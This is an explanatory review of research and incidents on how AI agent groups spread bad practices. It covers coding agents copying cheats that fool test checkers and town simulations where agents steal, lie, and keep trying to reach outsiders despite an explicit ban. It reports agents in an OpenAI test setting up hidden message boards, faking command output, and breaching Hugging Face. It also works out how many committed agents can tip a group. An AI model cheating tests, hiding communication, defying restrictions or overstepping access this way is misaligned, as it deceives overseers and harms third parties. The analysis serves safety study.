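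Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made them more likely to post about their tasks (6.3 per cent, up from 3.2), mostly to flag the faulty test. The Claude agents told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports. No other model did so in more than 20 per cent of its reports.

### When the source has learned to cheat in training

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a very different ranking from these two studies, whose Claude results might suggest that some developers' models are immune. They gave small open models documents about how checking programs work, then trained them on hard programming problems with a checking program that could be fooled. Two of the resulting models served as sources. Other models then saw up to ten of a source's passing submissions,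 taken from different problems, before writing their own code.

One source usually cheated through a file that looked like ordinary test set-up, and the other usually cheated by ending the tests early. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak checker and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often some of the 14 models cheated after seeing ten examples.

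| Model | Cheat that looks like test set-up | Cheat that ends the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the smaller open models also had cheating rates near zero, possibly because they couldn't recognise or reproduce the trick. A low rate alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the ability to cheat or the willingness. GPT-5.5 has the ability, and it didn't always refrain. When its first attempt at a problem had failed and the software returned the error messages, it went on to cheat in up to 25 per cent of cases with the first source.

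These results don't contradict Vaid's, because the studies used different Claude models and different tasks. The models were Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and later versions may well be more resistant. Vaid's agents could see that a test contradicted the problem, and they had instructions for what to do if they couldn't finish. In the other study, the problems could be solved honestly, and the cheat could be mistaken for useful infrastructure. Nobody has yet reported how Opus 5.5 responds to that kind of cheat, so its clean record on faulty tests doesn't show that it resists cheating in general.

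Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose that a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats, and that each new agent reads k of them. The chance that it reads one cheat is about kx. If it then cheats with probability θ, about kxθ of all new attempts are successful cheats. Agents that see only honest work pass honestly with probability u. The share of cheats among passing submissions therefore changes from x to about Rx, where

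R = kθ/u

Cheats become rarer if R is below 1 and more common if it is above 1. For example, if agents read five submissions, copy a cheat 10 per cent of the time and solve 80 per cent of the problems honestly, R is 0.63, and a 1 per cent share of cheats falls to about 0.1 per cent after five rounds. If they solve only 30 per cent honestly, R is 1.67 and the same share grows to about 13 per cent, although the formula becomes less accurate as cheats become common.

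The same agents can spread a cheat on hard problems and lose it on easy ones, where plenty of honest work passes and the cheat makes up a smaller share. In the experiments, cheats generally became less common across the full set of problems, but on problems that a model solved no more than half the time, they often persisted after the original source had left. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents even amplified one cheat from one agent to the next, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

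Vaid's problems are an extreme case by this standard, because honest code never passes all the tests, so the only accepted solutions are cheats. Most tests in a real project are presumably correct, so cheating should usually spread more slowly there. It would spread fastest in the parts of a project where agents are struggling.

Cheats also spread without shared code. When a source wrote plans for other agents to carry out, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on up to 41 per cent of the problems. Agents that assigned work tended to favour the source over an honest version of the same model, apparently because its submissions passed so often. Most reviewing agents let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the weak checker. In each case an automated pass misled an agent about the quality of the work, much as the "accepted" label did in Vaid's teams.

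### Five simulated towns

Coding experiments last minutes or hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days to see whether conduct changes over a longer period. Each town had ten agents with jobs and memories, a town hall where they could vote, and limited resources they needed to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools to commit them. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models.

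| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude agents have attracted the most attention. In a web article about its study, *Emergence World*, Emergence AI wrote that they "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when mixed with other agents, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, two of them thefts, all committed by one of the two Claude agents. Three violations are too few to tell whether the agent learned from its peers, lapsed occasionally, or was responding to being robbed or short of resources.

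The changes in the other direction were much larger. Grok agents committed violations about a tenth as often as they had in the Grok-only town, and Gemini agents also offended somewhat less. If the Claude agents learned bad norms from their neighbours, the same process could explain why the Grok agents improved. But the Grok-only town lost all its agents within four days, so the circumstances being compared were also very different.

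The results for lying were different again. In the Claude-only town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. They confirmed no such cases among Claude agents in the mixed town. A lower count was likely there because the town had two Claude agents instead of ten, but the result gives little support to the idea that Claude agents generally behaved worse in the mixed town.

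Akkil and colleagues report detailed figures for only one run of each town. They repeated each set-up several times and found the same broad outcomes, but specific numbers varied, so a difference as small as the one for Claude could disappear in another run. They present the results as illustrations, not causal findings about the models. Emergence AI's article is less cautious and reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations. The company has a commercial interest in the subject. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and the company's article ends by arguing that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures.

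## Is a coordinated group harder to correct than independent agents?

Suppose that 100 agents all follow a bad practice and an overseer corrects ten of them. If the agents work independently, the correction changes those ten and no others. If they can see one another's choices, the ten may go back to the old practice because nearly everyone around them still follows it, or they may lead the other 90 to change too. A group can therefore be harder or easier to correct than the same number of independent agents, depending on how many members the overseer corrects and whether they stay corrected.

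The comparison is only fair if both the group and the independent agents would continue the bad practice if nobody corrected them. Many members of the stuck groups that De Marzo and colleagues simulated would improve without correction once separated, so comparing those groups with their own separated members isn't fair. A fair comparison would use independent agents that each persist without influence from the others, for example because their instructions all contain the same faulty line.

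### Corrections that last and corrections that don't

Take a large group with a majority force (β) of 2 and a bias (h) of 0.1 towards the good option, A. If this group is stuck on the bad option, B, about 96 or 97 of every 100 agents support B at any moment, according to the formula for the agents' replies.

If an overseer switches ten of every 100 agents to A but leaves them free to change again, each of the ten sees a group in which more than 85 per cent still support B. Each then has about a 93 per cent chance of returning to B at its next reply. One-off corrections would move the group to A only if the overseer switched about 37 of every 100 agents at once. That would bring support for B below 60 per cent, and from there the group tends to drift to A without further correction.

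But if the ten corrected agents hold to A whatever the others do, they are just enough to bring over the other 90. With only nine committed agents, about 81 of the 100 would stay on B. In a group with β = 3 and the same bias, all but one or two of the other 90 would stay on B with ten committed agents, and it would take 19 to move the group.

These numbers are averages for large groups. In an actual group of 100, chance would make the cutoff between nine and ten less exact, but the general pattern would still be a threshold. Each correction to independent agents fixes one agent, while correcting a coupled group has little effect below the threshold and changes nearly the whole group above it. An overseer who corrects agents one at a time and returns each to the group may never reach the threshold.

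### Adding committed agents and taking them away

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group stays changed after the pressure on it ends. They added committed agents, which they call stubborn agents, to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later withdrew them. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", 35 committed agents supporting the latter moved the group to their side, and it stayed there after they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original position after the committed agents left, even though there had been 225 of them, more than four for every ordinary agent.

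As in the earlier simulations, the agents' bias on the gender pair is weak enough for an opposing majority to last, but their bias on the energy pair is too strong, so even overwhelming pressure had no permanent effect on that pair.

Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. A piece of iron, for example, can stay magnetised after the magnet is gone. The agents remembered nothing, so once the committed agents had left, their effect persisted only through the other agents' current choices.

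The researchers also changed the pressure gradually. They started with 30 committed agents on one side, reduced the number to zero, built up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the process. On the gender pair, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents kept its position well past the point where the pressure changed direction, then switched abruptly. With no committed agents present, the group's position depended on which side it had come from.

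This gradual test may exaggerate how strongly groups resist change. After each change, the group had only 50 steps to adjust before measurement began. If a step is one agent's reply, as it is elsewhere in the paper's methods, each agent had answered only about once by then. A group that was still adjusting would look more resistant than it was. The test with 35 agents is better evidence because the group stayed changed when no pressure remained.

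### Calculating the tipping point

The tipping point is the ratio of committed to ordinary agents above which the whole group changes sides. De Marzo and colleagues calculated it by adding the committed agents to what each ordinary agent sees. Let M be the collective opinion of everyone together, z the ratio of committed to ordinary agents, and s the side that the committed agents support (+1 for A, −1 for B). The group stops drifting when

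M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M)

When few committed agents are on the opposing side, this equation has a stable solution in which the ordinary agents keep their old position. As z grows, that solution and a neighbouring unstable one move towards each other until they merge and disappear, leaving the group with no stable state on its old side.

The researchers compared the predicted ratios with those at which groups switched in the gradual tests, across all nine models. Individual measurements varied, but on average they closely matched the predictions. As with the limit for stuck majorities, replies from single agents were enough to predict what a group would do. That doesn't show that the same ratios would apply to agents with memories, reasons and work to do. In the naming game, where agents do remember, the share of committed agents needed to change a group ranged from none to two thirds.

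De Marzo and colleagues warn that fewer than 10 per cent adversarial agents can sometimes tip a group of 50 or more. They associate this with opinion pairs "deep in the metastable region", but their formula implies that so few agents can push a group away from the option its members favour only when the majority force, β, is below about 1.5 and the bias is close to zero. Members of such a group conform only weakly, so an overseer could push the group back almost as easily. A strong majority force makes a group harder to recover, but also much harder to capture.

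### A worked example with 50 agents

For 50 ordinary agents with a bias of 0.1 towards A, the next figures give the number of committed agents needed to move the group in each direction. They are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments, and they hold strictly only for large groups.

At the tipping point, the two sides of the equation for M also have the same slope, which gives 1 + z = β(1 − tanh² u). Here u is the size of β(M + h), ignoring its sign. Putting this back into the equation and simplifying leaves

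(1 − tanh u)(u + β(1 ± h)) = 1

with a plus sign when committed agents for A are returning a stuck group from B, and a minus sign when committed agents for B are pushing a group away from A. After finding the positive value of u that satisfies this, we get the ratio from z = β(1 − tanh² u) − 1.

For the return at β = 2, u is about 0.806 and tanh u is about 0.667, so the left side is 0.333 × 3.006 = 1.00, as required. The ratio is 2 × 0.555 − 1, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 50 gives 5.5, so the group needs six committed agents.

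| Direction | Majority force | u | Tipping ratio z | Committed agents for a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from B to A | 2 | 0.806 | 0.109 | 6 |
| Return from B to A | 3 | 1.016 | 0.229 | 12 |
| Push from A to B | 2 | 0.691 | 0.283 | 15 |
| Push from A to B | 3 | 0.915 | 0.430 | 22 |

At β = 2, an attacker needs 15 agents and an overseer needs 6, because the members' own bias favors the overseer. Without that bias, each would need 10. A stronger majority force raises the numbers to 22 and 12, which narrows the overseer's relative advantage.

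An overseer facing 50 independent agents would have to correct all 50. Here, six or 12 committed agents convert the rest, and the overseer can then withdraw them because the new majority sustains itself. This is the best argument that coupling can make correction easier. But with only five committed agents, an overseer would see little change at β = 3 and might wrongly conclude that the method does not work.

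The advantage depends on the agents leaning towards the option the overseer wants. The formula doesn't account for which option is good. If agents lean towards the bad practice, perhaps because it helps them pass a test, the numbers swap and the overseer needs 15 or 22 committed agents to restore the good one. The restored majority would also be less secure, because six or 12 committed agents could overturn it.

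### Four ways to correct the group

Besides adding committed agents, an overseer could free the stuck group by changing every agent's instructions, reducing what the agents see of one another, or restarting the group from an even split. The table shows what each method would require in the same example.

| Correction | With β = 2 | With β = 3 | After the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every agent's instructions | Raise the bias from 0.1 to above 0.27 | Raise the bias from 0.1 to above 0.43 | Group stays on A |
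| Add committed agents | 6 agents | 12 agents | Group stays on A |
| Reduce what agents see | Lower β to below about 1.37 | Lower β to below about 1.37 | Group stays on A if enough agents have moved |
| Restart from an even split | Succeeds about 93% of the time | Succeeds about 93% of the time | Nothing to undo |

**Changing the instructions** works only if it shifts the bias past the limit at which a bad majority can no longer last. When a single agent is shown an evenly split list, its share of replies for A would have to rise from 60 to about 74 per cent at β = 2, and from 65 to about 93 per cent at β = 3. A weaker instruction can look successful in that test but fail in the group. If it raised the bias to 0.25 at β = 2, a single agent shown an even split would pick A 73 per cent of the time, but about 90 per cent of a large stuck group would stay on B. The same instruction would improve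 independent agents straight away, so a coupled group is harder to correct with mild instructions.

An instruction strong enough to move the group to A can be temporary. The overseer can later restore the original wording and the group will stay at A, because hysteresis keeps a good majority in place just as it does a bad one.

One advantage of using committed agents is that nobody has to change the ordinary ones. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority that posts more than the others can seem larger than it is, so it needs fewer members to tip the group. This would help an attacker who can write to the shared record. Six well-behaved agents, however, may achieve little if little of their work appears in the record.

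**Reducing what agents see** weakens the majority force. Lowering β from 3 to 2 would halve the number of committed agents needed, but it would not end the bad majority by itself. With a bias of 0.1, that requires β below about 1.37. Hiding the other agents' choices completely would be enough. If each agent then replied as it does to an even split, about 30 of the 50 would pick A at β = 2, and about 32 at β = 3. The group would still be far from agreement but well past the dividing line, so it would usually move to A once the overseer showed the choices again.

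Showing each agent fewer peers has a less predictable effect than hiding them all. Agents in the naming game reached agreement even though each met only one partner at a time. Some models follow a majority more closely when they see fewer peers, so an overseer who tries to weaken conformity this way could strengthen it instead.

**Restarting from an even split** usually moves the group to whichever option the agents are biased towards. With 50 agents it still fails about 7 per cent of the time, because a run of early replies for B can carry the group back across the dividing line. If the agents had no bias, the group would be equally likely to settle on either option, and if they leaned towards B, it would usually return to B. The overseer also has to clear anything that shows agents the old majority, such as an old shared record, because new agents that read it don't start from an even split.

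Outside the model, a correction may spread in ways that none of these four captures. In Vaid's coding teams, a single honest warning could prevent much of the cheating, but a visible rejection often didn't end the bad example's influence.

### Why larger groups stay stuck longer

An overseer might also do nothing and wait for the group to abandon the bad norm by chance. In the example with β = 2, support for A would have to rise from about 2 of the 50 agents to about 20 while the majority kept pulling dissenters back. The expected wait is roughly 50,000 rounds, where each agent answers once per round.

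For 100 agents, escape takes more than 100 million rounds. The same proportion of agents still has to support A, but that now means about 40 agents instead of 20, and each extra dissenter needed multiplies the odds against escape.

As a group grows, deliberate correction gets harder much more slowly than self-correction does. The tipping ratio stays the same as long as β and h do, so at β = 2 it takes 11 committed agents to tip a group of 100 and 110 to tip a group of 1,000. Restarting even becomes more reliable, since a group of 500 that starts from an even split would almost never end on B. An overseer may therefore still be able to correct a large group that is bad at correcting itself.

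The agents' responses may also change with group size. De Marzo and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini lists for groups of 20 to 500 agents, using three opinion pairs. In the larger groups, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. In the team's earlier experiment, by contrast, most models followed the majority less closely as the list grew. If the bias in the worked example fell to zero, the overseer would need ten committed agents for every 50 ordinary ones at β = 2, instead of six. The researchers infer from the trend that larger groups are at least as likely to get stuck as smaller ones. That is reasonable for these models, though three opinion pairs are a small basis for it.

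### A longer test in eight simulated towns

Agents at work have histories, plans and stored files, any of which could make a bad practice persist. Emergence World 2, Emergence AI's second study of simulated towns, offers some evidence on this. The company released the results in September 2026 (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*).

The study began on 29 June with eight towns that had the same starting state and the same ten character profiles, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Agents could talk, vote, run code and transfer money using more than 120 tools. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek v4 Pro, and the eighth used a mix of models. Most towns lasted 16 days, but the Grok town ended on the fourth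 day, when all ten agents had been out of energy for 24 hours.

The agents influenced one another's vocabulary, but that doesn't show that group influence kept harmful behaviour going. Qubit reports that every town developed its own jargon, and that each expression started with one agent before the others picked it up. In the Claude town, for example, "name-first" came to mean putting one's own name to a claim.

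#### A link that came back after 46 hours

The researchers staged a phishing attack (an attempt to trick agents into following harmful instructions) from the fourth day to the seventh. The first messages linked to a page that promised free money and supplied code to run, and later ones contained the code itself. All seven towns still running recognised the threat and warned their members, according to Inc. Russia, but some agents still used the material.

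No town removed the traces of the attack. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent tried to open the attacker's link again about 46 hours after the attack ended, but the page was offline. Techno-Science notes that someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

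Qubit traces the link to an old message, while Techno-Science describes an address that the agents had memorised. Either way, one agent with access to old text could have done this without pressure from its peers. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on single agents, describes planted instructions that stay dormant in an agent's memory until a related request brings them back. The 46-hour delay is good evidence that harmful material can outlast an attack, but it doesn't help much in judging whether groups are harder to correct.

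#### A false memo and its refutation

On the tenth day, the researchers sent every agent a false memo stating that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the simulated towns. No town checked the claim before acting on it. The Gemini town passed its first constitutional amendment in response after 78 minutes and five more over the following days.

Agents in the DeepSeek town investigated and published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, the town's agents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the refutation. The Claude town took two days to refute the memo publicly, and by then its agents had built further ideas around the supposed threat.

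Qubit attributes the slow correction in the DeepSeek town to the refutation not spreading widely enough, but that can't be the whole explanation. The agent that wrote the refutation had seen it, yet still referred to the threat about as often as the average resident. An equal share of the 500 references among ten residents would be 50 each. Its peers may have kept bringing the threat up, or the original memo may have remained in its memory alongside the refutation. The second possibility would affect an agent working alone just as much.

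#### An aim that outlasted four rounds of restrictions

The most relevant case is the Claude town, where agents analysing their economy concluded that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept this aim through four successive rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban on outside contact in their system instructions. A Bulgarian news report on the study, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, also describes agents that kept pursuing a goal after being told not to.

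When the researchers finally closed the route to the outside, the agents decided that further work was pointless and took a collective "vow of silence". Their messages to one another fell by about 81 per cent, although they had been told to keep working. Closing the route led to a new problem across the whole group, and separate agents could not have arranged such a joint vow.

These events resemble a majority holding out against new instructions, but they don't closely match the stuck groups in De Marzo's simulations. Those agents individually leaned away from the option they were stuck on, while nothing reported about the Claude town suggests that its members were reluctant to contact people. All ten were copies of the same model with the same reasons for wanting to contact people, and their plans were stored in memory. A single copy with a long-standing plan might have been just as persistent.

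Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, concludes that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions. The study shows that agents can cooperate on an aim researchers have tried to stop, but not how easily they do so. The researchers ran each town only once and, according to Inc. Russia, warned that the results can't show how often this happens.

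#### When other agents may have helped

On the thirteenth day, the researchers gave residents a search tool that could read other agents' private diaries and notes, and told them it came from a security breach. Six minutes later, an agent in the GPT town announced on the noticeboard that it would not search others' memories for material to use against them. No agent in that town read another's notes. In the Qwen town, an agent also announced that it would not look, but then looked six times.

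The announcement in the GPT town may have established a good norm before a bad one could form, which would be an example of coupling helping a group. It's equally possible that all ten copies would have refused without it. The Qwen agent's conduct shows that an agent may not keep its own public commitment, so announcements alone are a poor measure of how many committed agents a group has.

Inc. Russia also reports that some agents committed dozens or hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day in single-model towns but almost stopped when they lived beside other models. Better-behaved neighbours may have corrected them, but the mixed town also had different events and economic conditions. Its Grok agents still broke the rules more often than the rest.

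None of the accounts describes a comparison group of agents that worked alone. Each agent in such a group would run the same model with the same tools, stored memories and restrictions, but would receive no messages from other residents. If a lone Claude agent also kept trying to reach people after four rounds of restrictions, its persistence would come from its memory or from the model itself. If it gave up after the first round while the groups continued, the influence of other agents would be the more likely cause of the groups' persistence.

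## What have agent groups done outside designed experiments?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills individually when about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and nobody had put them in a team, given them a way to communicate or planned their cooperation.

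Two reports appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

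The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They describe it as often unreliable, and it was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the other counts below are therefore a model's estimates, with some human checks.

### How the agents came to share an aim

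The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

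Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not give access to the flag. One agent with such a task was looking for another way to pass when it noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory, a store from which all the agents installed software. The other agents could see the folders' names. Late on 8 July, the agent posted a request for ideas as a folder name, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names.

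The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned a pass, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without solving the task. OpenAI ran no such check, but the mistake gave hundreds of agents with different tasks the common aim of deceiving the scorer.

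The agents didn't need one another to make this mistake, though it may resemble the false agreement in the conformity experiments. Each could read the paper, and their instructions also said that other methods would fail. But the belief also spread through the board, where the agent that founded the board told a newcomer that the scorer was strict.

### How work and findings changed hands

That newcomer had the same task as the founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Other coordinators became more important during the attack. Nobody had appointed any of these coordinators, but the group did have leaders, unlike the groups in the experiments with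 letters and words.

The agents also made rules for sharing files and equipment. A file could have an "owner", and agents could use a "HOLD" to ask others to wait or a "VETO" to stop a plan. When one file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and took their silence as consent.

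Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. Several left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. Coordinators also recruited agents for experiments that would probably make those agents fail their tasks. One agent was reluctant, but after another urged it to honour its commitment, it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go".

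The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next day it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the method and published it for the rest. The share of agents on the board that took part then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

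Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report gives a similar motive. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer was more often the main motive. They had a model classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The motives often overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

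### Objections that worked and objections that didn't

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was "malicious". They quote the refusal from its private reasoning, which the other agents couldn't read, and they report no effect on those agents. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials.

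Only one objection on the board succeeded. An agent had found a way into someone's email account and asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The veto probably worked because the first agent had asked the group before acting. An agent that left quietly did not influence the group in this way.

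No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, including one that found an exposed private key and asked the group to contain the exposure urgently.

### When people noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen agents using Artifactory to exchange messages well before the attack.

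| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Continued to exchange messages |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert found a board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Kept using the board until Artifactory failed on 4 July |
| 5–7 July | Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access, replaced Artifactory, which erased the messages, and resumed testing | Started new boards on 8 July |
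| 19–20 July | After another alert, staff stopped ExploitGym and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Lost access to the boards |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

The attack had largely ended before OpenAI knew about it, and no objection or new instruction ever turned the group around. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and by 25 July it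 had stopped all use and training of the research model.

The events also show two ways a correction can fail. First, erasing the messages in early July did not remove the agents' readiness to create a board, and they had a new one within a day of the restart. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. Second, code and an encrypted signing key from the earlier activity remained in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator access, without needing contact with the agents that had put them there.

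### Did the agents follow a majority?

The laboratory experiments suggest that agents may have joined the attack because most others had. One agent's reasoning fits this explanation: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents that found the board after the attack had started also joined very quickly.

Majority-following can't easily explain how the attack grew, though. When only 20 per cent of the agents were taking part, following the majority should have kept the others out. Its influence may have been weak because the other agents were divided among several projects, but it would not have drawn them into the attack. Participation rose quickly when an agent published a method that worked, which gave the others a practical reason to join, as with the cheats in Vaid's coding teams.

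The agents' stated reasons support the same conclusion. Of the 100 agents whose motives the model classified, 97 mentioned the scorer and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. This doesn't rule out conformity, because agents can leave real influences out of their reasoning. Conformity may have mattered more once most agents had joined, but the attack was also producing more results by then, so the two influences can't be separated by timing.

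### Did copies of one model have the same idea?

Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and several of their ideas arose more than once. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. In May, an agent in a training run had already searched Hugging Face for a missing file because it guessed that its task came from there.

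But information certainly passed between the agents, because they used credentials and code that others had posted, and similar training does not allow an agent to guess a password. Wijk and colleagues could sometimes trace this step by step. One agent looked at a mailbox seven minutes after another had created it, wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention", and then made its own mailbox.

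The agents' attempts to falsify their own transcripts involved both independent invention and copying. At least three agents seem to have faked the output of a command before the technique became common, but none of them appears to have published code that was easy to reuse. Another agent published such code on the afternoon of 9 July, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had faked command output. The investigators had to reconstruct the times, so the order of the first few cases is uncertain.

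### Did the test give them all the same reason?

The evidence for a shared incentive is strong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Part of the difference may be because agents stuck on an impossible task had longer to explore, as OpenAI found that participation could rise with the amount of reasoning an agent did.

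The incentive to pass explains why the agents looked for ways to cheat, but it explains less well why some gave up their own chances of passing. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had seen the flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them. However, one agent that still had a very large budget objected at first that a risky experiment would forfeit its chance, then agreed after others pressed it. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. If so, the agents' willingness to help one another came partly from their shared training.

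The most likely explanation is that impossible tasks made the agents search for a cheat, their training made them ready to cooperate, and the board let hundreds of them use what one had found. The reports establish that agents influenced one another by sharing information and assigning work, but not that any agent joined because of how many others had.

Four comparisons would help to separate the explanations.

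| Comparison | What it would measure | What the two reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same tasks that never found the board | How often copies attack Hugging Face without contact | No such rate |
| Agents with solvable tasks that read the board | Whether contact is enough without the incentive | The share of discussed tasks that were unsolved, but no joining rate |
| One agent shown different numbers of attackers and the same working method | The pull of the majority | No such test |
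| Different models reading the same messages | How much depends on shared training | The share of attackers using each model, but not how often each joined after reading |

The first comparison is the most important, but researchers could not make it from the transcripts. OpenAI selected most of them because they mentioned the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever seeing the board would probably be missing. Researchers could use the tens of thousands of other agents in the test as a comparison group if they matched the agents by task and running time.

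To make the third comparison, researchers would need to replay the moment an agent joined, but with an edited board. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Researchers could still try the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, but few of the attackers used it, so the result might not apply to the rest.

According to The Decoder, METR has also argued that investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered this, reporting that in one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The independent investigation did not cover training, so this finding comes only from OpenAI's own review.

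### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a much larger and more varied population. As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, and earn a reputation score called karma. Many also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). They therefore arrive with different instructions and histories, and often with a human operator who can change both.

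*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It measured how activity varied between agents, how posts gained popularity, how discussions were structured and when agents responded. Many of the patterns matched those in human communities, but some differed.

This resemblance doesn't show that the agents imitate one another. If a few posts receive most of the comments, agents may be commenting where others already have, but the site may also be showing popular posts to more of them. Models trained on human forums could also have learned which posts usually get replies, and so choose the same ones independently.

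Human operators make the problem worse, because if many of them tell their agents to discuss the same subject, the agents will seem to have formed a convention themselves. People may also write posts themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database containing millions of Moltbook's access keys. Agents register with these keys, so anyone who obtained one could presumably post under an agent's name. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a New York Post article suggesting that humans were behind some widely shared posts about an AI takeover.

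Researchers disagree about human involvement in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users "in the interaction loop", while De Marzo and Garcia note a continuing debate about human presence and the verification of agents. Their caution seems wiser, since an operator can shape what an agent writes without posting.

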